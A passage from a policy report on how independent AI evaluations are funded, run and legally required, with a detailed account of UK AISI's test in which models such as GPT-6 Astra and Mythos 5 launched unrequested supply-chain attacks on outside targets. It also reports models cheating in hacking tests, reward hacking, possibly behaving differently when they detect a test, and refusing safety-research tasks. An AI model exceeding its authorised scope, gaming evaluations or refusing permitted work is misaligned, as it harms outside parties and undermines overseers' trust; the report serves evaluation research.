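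An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer, or has friends there, may hesitate to embarrass it. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. It has since adopted a policy of weighing the skills a project needs against possible bias.

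Koivula and Tlaie propose that an assessor working with only one company should give way to another after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must. Rotation could break a series of comparable results if each new assessor brought its own test, so the outgoing and incoming assessors would both need to run the old test during the handover. Rotation would not stop an assessor's employees from taking jobs at the company. A compulsory waiting period would deal with that more directly.

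An honest evaluator can still give a misleading picture if its funder pays only for certain tests. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that dramatic findings about what models can do get more publicity, and that developers also benefit because alarming capabilities make their products look powerful. He thinks a rate of 1% makes almost as good a headline as one of 50%. If so, evaluators get little credit for measuring rates precisely, which is most of the work in a behavioural series.

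Leicht also objects that many evaluators share funders with the policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so critics can accuse the campaigners of creating work for their allies. He would prefer evaluators to be ordinary businesses, hired by government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry. This would separate evaluators from the campaigns, but their clients would still decide what they tested.

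Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent evaluation, and that evaluators submit a plan before each assessment. Publishing the plan would make it harder to drop an awkward test later, but it would not help if the funder had never asked for a particular test, such as one for sycophancy.

### The pooled assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie want to end direct payments from developers to evaluators. The leading AI companies would instead pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spent $19 billion to $100 billion, this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each, which they compare to the average audit fee of a large American company. Philanthropists could add to the fund.

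The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and could start by expanding its AI Safety Fund. That fund has amounted to over $10 million since late 2023, according to an update reproduced by Longterm Wiki, so a single large company's yearly contribution could exceed it.

Several features are meant to stop contributors from steering the money:

- An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
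- A formula would set each contribution, so a company could not offer more in return for a favour.
- Assessors would have to meet published criteria and use approved methods.
- Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

These protections are weaker than they look while membership is voluntary. A company could threaten to leave after a bad report, and it is hard to see how the fund could then penalise it. Industry would also help write the criteria and the list of approved methods, and these might exclude an unwelcome test before anyone applied for money to run it. The formula is also weak because a developer that rents its computing may have little capital spending of its own.

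Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory version, in which legislation would require companies to pay in advance on a sliding scale based on the work's complexity. An official body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the work. Companies could object to an evaluator that lacked the right skills or had a documented conflict of interest, but could not choose a replacement. Two of the four authors work for Humane Intelligence, and all four are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so their field stands to gain from such a fund.

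The precedents cited for this design support parts of it. Publicly traded American companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work, and they face legal action if they don't. But those companies still hire their own auditors, so the example supports collecting a levy more than assigning evaluators. Illinois's new audit law also has developers "retain" the auditor, as Charnock and colleagues note. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent, since it can appoint a reviewer itself and make the firm under review pay.

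Other examples show how to protect independence after companies have paid. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board for six years. The Board hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta cannot take the money back, but the Board depends on the company for later payments. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from the American government and the motor industry. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, and each is independent of the sponsors and of the other committee.

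The table compares these ways of paying for a behavioural test that has to run every year.

| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Main risk to the series |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors change their priorities |
| Public grants or contracts | A government body | Budget cuts, or a shift towards other subjects such as security |
| Direct fees | Usually the developer | The developer stops paying after a bad result |
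| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Companies leave, or influence the list of approved methods |
| Compulsory levy | A separate administrator | The law is never passed, or it leaves out behaviour |

A compulsory levy gives companies the least control over an evaluator's income, but it takes the longest to set up. A sycophancy test on released models is cheap enough for a foundation or public grant to fund in the meantime. Funding from several sources would offer some protection if one failed.

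### Who should build the test

Funders have to decide which organisation should develop each test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), compares four options: a government institute can build the test alone, build it jointly with contractors or fund others to build it, or developers can build it themselves. The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing between these options, but the main text numbers only eight, four about the risk and four about the method. The table applies the eight criteria to the objection test, which measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user disagrees.

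| Criterion | The objection test |
|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Moderate: the questions need reliable answers, and the objections need to be plausible |
| Sensitive information | None, so nobody needs a security clearance |
| Urgency | Moderate: people already use these models, but earlier tests provide a starting point |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Mixed for developers, because users often like agreement |
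| Access to models | An ordinary account is enough for released models |
| Cost of development | Fairly low, since each exchange is short |
| Expertise in the method | High: small changes in wording can change the result |
| Ease of checking | High: outsiders can rerun the public questions and inspect the grading |

The memo recommends first identifying which organisations could build a test, then choosing the most suitable. Universities, non-profits, government institutes and developers could all build this one. To choose between them, Thurnherr and colleagues ask which would work fastest and which are independent enough. If a candidate's interests conflict with the public's, they also ask whether a public body could detect a faulty test.

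On these criteria, a public body should probably fund a university or non-profit team to build the test. A developer's version could be a useful addition because outsiders could check it. For studies of whether a model's unclassified advice would help someone make a biological weapon, the memo similarly recommends funding several outside teams and perhaps requiring developers to produce some tests that others can verify. It would have government institutes build tests only in cases such as bioweapons tests that need classified information and extensive access to the model.

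For a test of whether a model hides its intentions, the criteria might instead favour a developer or an outside team with deep access, since the memo notes that deception is hard to assess without examining a model's inner workings. Thurnherr and colleagues designed the criteria for tests of capabilities and safeguards, so using them for tests of behaviour goes beyond their original purpose. The criteria also have no fixed weights, so two officials could apply the same list and choose different organisations.

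### Paying to keep an old test running

None of the Oxford criteria covers who will maintain a test. A common complaint is that funders would rather pay for new tests than for maintaining old ones, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Leicht's argument about publicity concerns evaluators more than their funders, and he offers no data on grants. Checking the complaint properly would require comparing how often funders accept proposals for new tests and proposals to repeat existing ones.

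METR is a partial counterexample. Donations have sustained its time-horizon series through several revisions, and its new commitments will fund projects that include tracking how much AI systems speed up their own development. Donors will evidently support repeated measurement when the subject seems important enough. However, both subjects concern capability, and a chart of rapidly growing abilities attracts more attention than a sycophancy rate that barely changes from year to year.

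Kalkar and colleagues would divide their compulsory fund into five accounts. One would be a protected reserve for replication, retesting and incident response, and neither the companies that paid in nor the original evaluators could veto its use. But the administrator would release the money only when documented risks or evidence justified it, so a routine yearly rerun might not qualify. The main account, which would pay for planned evaluations and monitoring, would suit a yearly test better if the administrator committed the money for several years at a time.

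## What governments test and what laws require

Governments can fund repeated tests and pass laws that give evaluators access to models. So far, the main institutes in Britain and the United States have budgets but almost no legal power over developers, so they rely on developers to let them test unreleased models voluntarily. Newer laws place duties on developers, but few of those duties involve a common test.

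### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it studies the risks of advanced AI so that the government can respond to them. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but it feeds its findings into regulation and works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

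UK AISI's index of its work lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft that began in May 2026. The institute publishes many of its findings, as well as software such as Inspect, the testing package that METR adopted. However, its reports follow no fixed timetable, and the tests it describes differ from model to model.

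The institute's work on hacking is the easiest for outsiders to follow. In May 2026, it reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete by themselves had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It also tracks how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. By mid-2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

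Changes in the test can undermine even this work. In December 2026, the institute announced results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network.

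A setup error also gave the models more access to the internal network than the institute intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will correct this and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Readers can compare a later model with the two Astra models only if the institute reruns at least one Astra model on the new version.

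The institute's work on behaviour is more scattered. During 2026, it published a study of how a user's phrasing affects sycophancy, a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, and a report that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. It has also studied more than once whether models sabotage safety research, though it was still developing its methods. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants inside an imagined AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage. Two Claude models often refused to engage with the safety work, which makes that result harder to interpret.

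### The American centre

UK AISI's American counterpart is part of NIST. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It focuses on national security risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Developers often give it models with reduced or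 no safeguards, and it can test them in classified settings.

This work can improve a product without letting outsiders compare models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre's staff combined these flaws with an attack on the AI model itself and could take over a user's session about half the time. That finding was useful to OpenAI, but readers cannot tell from it whether the next agent was more secure.

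The centre's public record shrank in 2026. In May, the Commerce Department took down web pages about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre's leadership also changed. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director.

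The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two unnamed former government officials who say that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year. UK AISI's budget is about eight times as large on the Associated Press's figures, and almost six times as large on Transformer's.

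The centre's testing has had little visible effect on government decisions. Transformer reports that the centre was only marginally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. The centre's staff had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline. No federal agency or developer has a legal duty to act on the centre's results.

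Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. In July 2026, UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and that the best scored roughly 67%. The answers have both harmless and harmful uses, and models usually gave them even when they recognised the danger.

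DualChem could become a public series, because Scale has kept the questions secret and already has results for many models. Scale asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. NIST's separate programme of blind tests has also started with subjects other than model behaviour. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) lists quantum science, genomics and public safety.

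Governments may also be able to test AI behaviour through their purchasing. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, arranged for the centre to help it evaluate AI tools. It had also drafted a contract clause that would let the government test a supplier's system for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the agency did not respond when asked whether it would publish its assessments.

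### Testing GPT-6 Astra for unrequested attacks

UK AISI's most detailed public test of a behaviour resulted from an accident. In July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs, it discovered that some models had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software maintained by someone unconnected with the exercise. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on.

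The institute then built a test to find out how often other models would do the same. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model wrote 100 scenarios in which an AI agent has to solve a difficult hacking exercise against a stated set of targets.
2. In most scenarios, the agent starts with a summary of earlier attempts that failed. Access to the internet appears to have been left on by accident.
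3. Claude Opus 5 simulates the tools, websites and people that the agent deals with, through an internal version of Petri. Nothing the agent does reaches a real system.
4. The agent gets five attempts at each scenario, with up to 200 turns in each.
5. Language models grade the transcripts, using instructions that researchers checked against human judgement. The researchers then record how far each attack progressed.

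The researchers excluded ten scenarios from their main comparison because Astra had misbehaved in them most often in early testing, leaving 90. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but it faced fewer scenarios than the other two.

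Chance is very unlikely to explain the 23-percentage-point gap between Astra and Sol. Ninety scenarios with five attempts each give 450 runs. If attempts at the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier password example, those runs are equivalent to about 205 independent ones. The margin of error would then be about 6 percentage points for Astra and 3 for Sol.

In the ten scenarios that the researchers had set aside, Astra carried out the final stage of the attack in 26 of 50 runs. When they added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs on these scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs.

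These rates do not estimate how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use. The institute switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking and designed the scenarios to tempt the model. But some runs ended before the model had finished setting up its attack, so a longer test might have produced higher rates. The test also covers only one kind of misconduct, which the institute knew to look for because of earlier incidents.

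The most serious problem is that Astra was tested in a simulation and often discussed whether its surroundings were real. It sometimes cited their artificiality as a reason to go ahead. Souly and colleagues give three reasons why the result is still worrying. First, Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had described as probably real. Second, its talk of a simulation may have been an excuse for the attacks and not their cause, since some of its evidence was false, such as a claim that a 64-character code had only 63 characters. Third, the attacks broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real. But if Astra breaks rules more readily when it treats its surroundings as fake, the rate measured in the test would overstate the danger outside it.

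### Whether the test can be repeated

UK AISI has already rerun the test on more models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight. The last column gives the share of runs in which a model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
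|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Astra's rate rose from 29% to 32% between the two reports, probably because the second used all 100 scenarios, including ten that the researchers had put aside. Adding those ten would raise the rate from 29.2% to about 31.5%. They could also make Astra look slightly worse compared with the other models, because the researchers had picked them for showing Astra behaving badly.

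An even earlier version of the test produced the figures in OpenAI's system card, where Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The institute later made the simulation more realistic and improved its methods for detecting when a model had recognized the simulation. Someone who saw the three figures without the methods behind them might think Astra had become almost three times as likely to attack.

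The fall from 60% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 to 0% for its Opus 5.5 is also hard to interpret. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of Anthropic's later models. The fall could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better behaviour.

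Asking models what they would do can't reliably replace the simulation. In a separate experiment, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of the July incident and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 correctly answered that an attack would harm someone, but it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

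UK AISI could run the test on GPT-6.2 Astra or any later model if the developer supplied a version without its filters and let the institute read the model's reasoning. To keep the results comparable, the institute would have to use the same scenarios, graders and simulator. The simulator is Opus 5, which Anthropic owns and could withdraw.

Outsiders couldn't repeat the test exactly, because the September report includes the opening material for only five of the scenarios and the institute used its own version of Petri. A university team could write similar scenarios and run them on a released model with the public version of Petri, but the developer's filters would usually be on. The team's results would describe the product more accurately but wouldn't extend the institute's series.

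The test therefore does well on independence and fairly well on documentation, and UK AISI has applied it to several generations of models. But the institute has not committed to testing each new model and publishing the result on a set date. It could make that commitment for released models without publishing the remaining scenarios.

### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under its new name, it has refocused on the science of evaluation, which it presents as a way to build trust in AI and support its adoption. Its first guide to good practice leaves out tests of what models tend to do.

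Members also test models together. In an exercise reported in July 2025, they examined AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Such exercises can show whether institutes in different countries and languages get the same results from the same test, which they would need to know before sharing the work of running a long series of tests. But this exercise was meant to improve methods for testing agents, not to track successive models.

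When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, three members published their own views on open questions, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises those views. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or contaminate later tests, such as hacking datasets and successful jailbreaks. Under that rule, evaluators could publish almost everything about a sycophancy test except its held-out questions.

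The Singaporean institute discussed how to test a complete AI system, including the tools and instructions around the model. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first ask which decision a test would inform and what result would change that decision. This advice is sensible for a single assessment, but it could discourage yearly reruns, whose main value may be in showing a trend that only becomes visible after several years.

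None of these positions binds the other members. The network plans to work next on agreed practices for testing agents' capabilities. If the American centre still can't publish its assessments, it may also be unable to follow the Canadian advice.

### Legal duties

Most of the legal measures require developers to document their safety work or submit to some kind of outside check. The table compares who does the testing and what the public gets. It describes the 2025 versions of the two California bills, because it is unconfirmed whether either has become law and in what form.

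| Measure | Who tests | Against what | How often | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Serious risks, with tests that can differ between developers | Around release, with regular updates for the most capable models | Summaries, where they help in assessing or reducing risk |
| EU AI Act: the Commission's own powers | The Commission or experts it appoints | The developer's legal duties, or a suspected serious risk | When the Commission decides | No duty to publish scores |
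| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor that the developer retains | The developer's compliance | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| California SB 813 | Private bodies approved by the state | Each body's own approved plan | As the plan provides | Yearly reports from the private bodies to state officials |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; it regulates auditors | Not applicable | Not applicable | A register of auditors |
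| New York RAISE Act | Mainly the developer | Its own safety framework | Unconfirmed for tests; a state office reports yearly | The framework and the state office's reports |
| White House accord | The companies, with an external auditor | The company's internal controls | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

**The European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. The voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to consider a model's tendencies, such as resisting changes to its goals. Sycophancy is not one of the four risks, although it could contribute to manipulation.

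Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The two main exceptions are when a model is at least as safe as another that the developer has already assessed, and when the developer makes a reasonable effort to find an evaluator but fails. The International Network's guide notes that the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, so another team should be able to get the same result from the same test. Two developers could still each meet that requirement with different tests.

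Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, test the model itself or through independent experts, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle, it could run the same behavioural test on several companies' models. But the Act limits such tests to cases where compliance is in doubt or the Commission is investigating serious risk, and does not require the Commission to repeat them. A proposed EU standards taskforce might eventually supply common methods.

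**American states.** Illinois's SB 315 goes further than a disclosure law by requiring developers to hire an outside auditor. California's SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. Because each organisation would follow its own plan, two certified models might have passed quite different tests, and developers could look for the least demanding certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to register with the state and follow conduct rules. It might improve audits that other laws require, but it would not itself require any.

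New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new state office will assess the developers and publish yearly reports. The Act does not set a common test, but the office could ask all the developers for results on one and include them in its yearly report.

**The federal government.** President Trump announced a voluntary safety pact in September 2026 after meeting executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). The pact includes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). By early November, the administration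 had not said how it would monitor compliance.

Federal changes since October have mainly concerned who is in charge. Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. No confirmed federal law or rule from this period requires outside tests of frontier models. In May, Tom's Hardware reported that bills to give the American centre a permanent legal basis had not passed, and that the administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release.

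### Whether audits would produce a public measure

Compulsory audits may not give the public comparable results, because an auditor may only have to check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and frameworks differ between developers.

Suppose company A promises to keep its models below a 5% flip rate on its own sycophancy test, and company B's framework does not mention sycophancy. An honest auditor could find that both companies complied. On a common test, A's model might abandon 8% of its correct answers when a user objects and B's 30%, but neither audit would show the difference. If A changed its test the following year, it could pass again even if its model had become more sycophantic.

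An audit can also penalise developers for making stricter promises. If A's model reached 6% on its own test, A would fail its audit, while B would still pass. The simplest way for A to pass would be to weaken its promise. Developers' frameworks already contain phrases such as "may consider", and an auditor would struggle to show that anyone had breached them.

Audits could still supply part of a public measure. An auditor with access to a developer's records could confirm that published scores came from the stated model, that the developer had reported every planned run, and that it had used the same test as the year before. These checks would let readers place more trust in a private test whose questions the developer has good reason to keep secret. The auditor would not need to invent a test or reveal the questions.

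To make results comparable between companies, a law or regulator would also have to specify the test and the behaviours it covers, require each developer to submit its models for testing, and set a date for publication. Car safety offers a precedent. The American road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data and shares it with the public, according to the Associated Press. A buyer can compare two cars because the agency puts both through the same crash, regardless of what the manufacturers promise in their safety policies.

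## Designs for a standing public measurement programme

A product-testing programme can last for decades without a law compelling companies to take part. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes the rating as voluntary, but carmakers submit their cars and advertise good results.

Five designs could keep a public measure of AI behaviour going, and three of them have precedents. One is modelled on Euro NCAP. Another has precedents in TREC and CASP, which are recurring scientific tests of text search and protein-structure prediction. The third has one in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The other two designs, outside testers for every release and a standards taskforce, exist only as proposals.

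| Design | Who chooses the tests | Who runs them | How testers get the models | Who pays | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers for every release | Developers | Independent non-profits | Developers submit them at least a week before release | Developers, governments and donors | Publicity and demands from large customers |
| Rating body, like Euro NCAP | The rating body | Approved laboratories | From normal supply, such as a dealer or an ordinary account | Whoever nominates the product | Public interest and regular revisions |
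| Recurring shared tests, like TREC and CASP | Scientific organisers | Entrants run their systems and organisers score the answers | Entrants volunteer | Mainly public funds | A calendar and shared data |
| Industry consortium, like AILuminate | A working group of companies, academics and civil society | The consortium | Agreements with developers | Members and sponsors | Continual replacement of test questions |
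| Public standards taskforce | Developers and evaluators, within common standards | Developers, regulators and outside evaluators | Developers' commitments, backed by law | Not settled | A legal duty to evaluate models |

### Outside testers for every release

A 2026 proposal would stop developers from producing their own launch scores. At least a week before release, a developer would give an outside organisation access to the new model and list the tests it wanted. The organisation would run those tests by a standard method and publish the results on launch day. If the developer preferred its own tools, the organisation would run the model with both the standard method and those tools, and report two scores. Developers could also give the organisation private tests to run on several companies' models, with only the results made public.

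The testers would be non-profits, perhaps with separate organisations for fields such as coding and biosecurity. Developers would help fund the testers but hold no board seats, and no tester would depend on a single funder.

This design would prevent the changes in method that spoiled comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. It would help less with measuring behaviour, because developers would still choose the tests. Almost all leading developers report capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks remains sparse, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A developer that publishes no sycophancy score today would have no reason to request one. To fill that gap, the testers would need to require every participating company to take a core set of tests.

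Developers would take part mainly to avoid embarrassment, because once one company accepted independent tests, its competitors' refusals would stand out. Large customers could add pressure by declining to buy untested models. Until testing organisations exist, developers could agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and jointly publish results for current and retired models. But they all now benefit from choosing how to present their own scores, so one of them has to give up that advantage before the others do.

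### A rating body on the Euro NCAP pattern

Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997, for seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars out of four, and the Rover 100 earned one. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* reports that leading manufacturers attacked the tests as so severe that no car could get four stars. Five months later, the Volvo S40 got four, the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997). The European Commission says that manufacturers were very hostile at first, but that several now use the stars in their advertising.

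Carmakers' hostility could not stop Euro NCAP, because testers can buy a car without its maker's permission. Its current *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) lets a manufacturer, a Euro NCAP member or a third party nominate any model that is on sale or about to be. Whoever nominates a car pays for its tests. A manufacturer that nominates a car before launch must accept publication of the results within six months of the first deliveries. If the car is still unrated six months after the first registrations, a member can take over and pay.

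A body like Euro NCAP could test any released AI model through an ordinary account, even if the developer objected. Several of Euro NCAP's rules against gaming its tests also have plausible equivalents for AI.

| Euro NCAP's rule | Possible rule for AI models |
|---|---|
| Test cars must match those on sale, and Euro NCAP selects them at random. | Testers use ordinary accounts and do not tell the developer which requests are tests. |
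| The laboratory checks the car's software version, and Euro NCAP publishes it. | Testers publish the model version and the dates of the test. |
| The basic rating counts only safety equipment that is standard across the range, and excludes equipment that needs a paid subscription. | Testers rate the default product, without optional filters. |
| If a car contains prototype parts, the manufacturer faces a retest and stricter selection of its next two models. | A developer that gives testers a special version can no longer submit models before release. |
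| No make can have more than three consecutive tests at one laboratory. | Evaluators take turns, with some overlap so that readers can compare their results. |
| A manufacturer that wants a retest after a poor result must find the cause, change production and update cars it has already sold. | A developer gets a new score only after giving the corrected model to all its users. |

When a retest replaces an invalid result, Euro NCAP does not publish the original. A public record of AI behaviour should instead show both scores, because people used the earlier model.

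Euro NCAP keeps its tests unchanged for three-year periods, and a car's rating remains valid for the rest of the current period and the next two, or roughly six to nine years (*Application of Star Rating*, 2025). Euro NCAP (2025) describes the 2026 revision as its largest since 2009. The organisation assessed a record number of cars in 2025, which its *InReview 2025* attributes partly to the announcement of tighter tests. Some manufacturers presumably wanted ratings under the easier rules. AI developers might also rush to be tested before an announced change, so the programme would need to publish the test version with every score.

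### Where the comparison with cars fails

AI evaluations resemble car emissions tests more than crash tests, because an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and pollute less during them, which American regulators exposed in 2015. Investigators could look for the software responsible, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without any engineer intending it. Buying access anonymously would stop a developer from treating testers differently, but the model might still notice something artificial in the scenario.

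From 2026, Euro NCAP checks the accuracy of cars' speed-limit information on real roads as well as on the test track, which brings the test closer to ordinary use, according to ETSC. AI testers have no equivalent public setting, because people's conversations with chatbots are private.

Models also change after release. In late April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to ChatGPT and withdrew it a few days later. A rating from March would have misled users during those days. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends combining periodic in-depth assessments with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of a model's public service. A rating body could rerun a small, fixed sample of scenarios every week and repeat the full test when the results shifted.

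Another advantage of car ratings is evidence that they predict safety on the road. The European Commission reports that cars with three or four stars are about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. Nobody yet has comparable evidence that users of a model with a low flip rate make better decisions.

### AI ratings that already exist

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies' practices, whereas a consumer rating would grade their products. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded companies on 35 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey, according to Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025). The highest grade was a C+. Two companies with the same grade could sell models that behave quite differently.

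Gray Swan (2026) launched a closer match, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on 1 December 2026. The tracker publishes results on 17 benchmarks, 12 of which the company developed with Nvidia. One covers reward hacking, on which outsiders have had little comparative data. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% over 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

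The differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be due to chance, but the order at the top is less certain. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, 25 scenarios are equivalent to at most about 83 independent trials, which is probably too few to distinguish 0.8% from 4.1%.

Gray Swan also tests models privately for developers. It says it pays for the public evaluations itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It plans to add models and benchmarks as AI advances, but has not committed to a timetable. The tracker therefore has much of what a rating body needs, but has no way to continue if the company's priorities change.

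### Recurring shared tests

NIST has run the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) since 1992. In a typical task, the organisers give every team the same documents and search topics. Each team runs its own system and submits a ranked list of documents. Human assessors then judge the relevance of documents from near the top of the teams' lists, and the organisers score every team against those judgements. Few teams could afford to build such a collection alone, so they have a practical reason to enter. New topics and tasks keep the exercise from becoming outdated.

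CASP, which has run every two years since 1994, has a neater way of keeping test answers secret. Its organisers find proteins whose structures laboratories have solved, or will soon solve, but have not published. Teams submit their predictions before the structures are released, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. Teams cannot train on unpublished structures, and laboratories produce new ones as part of their normal work.

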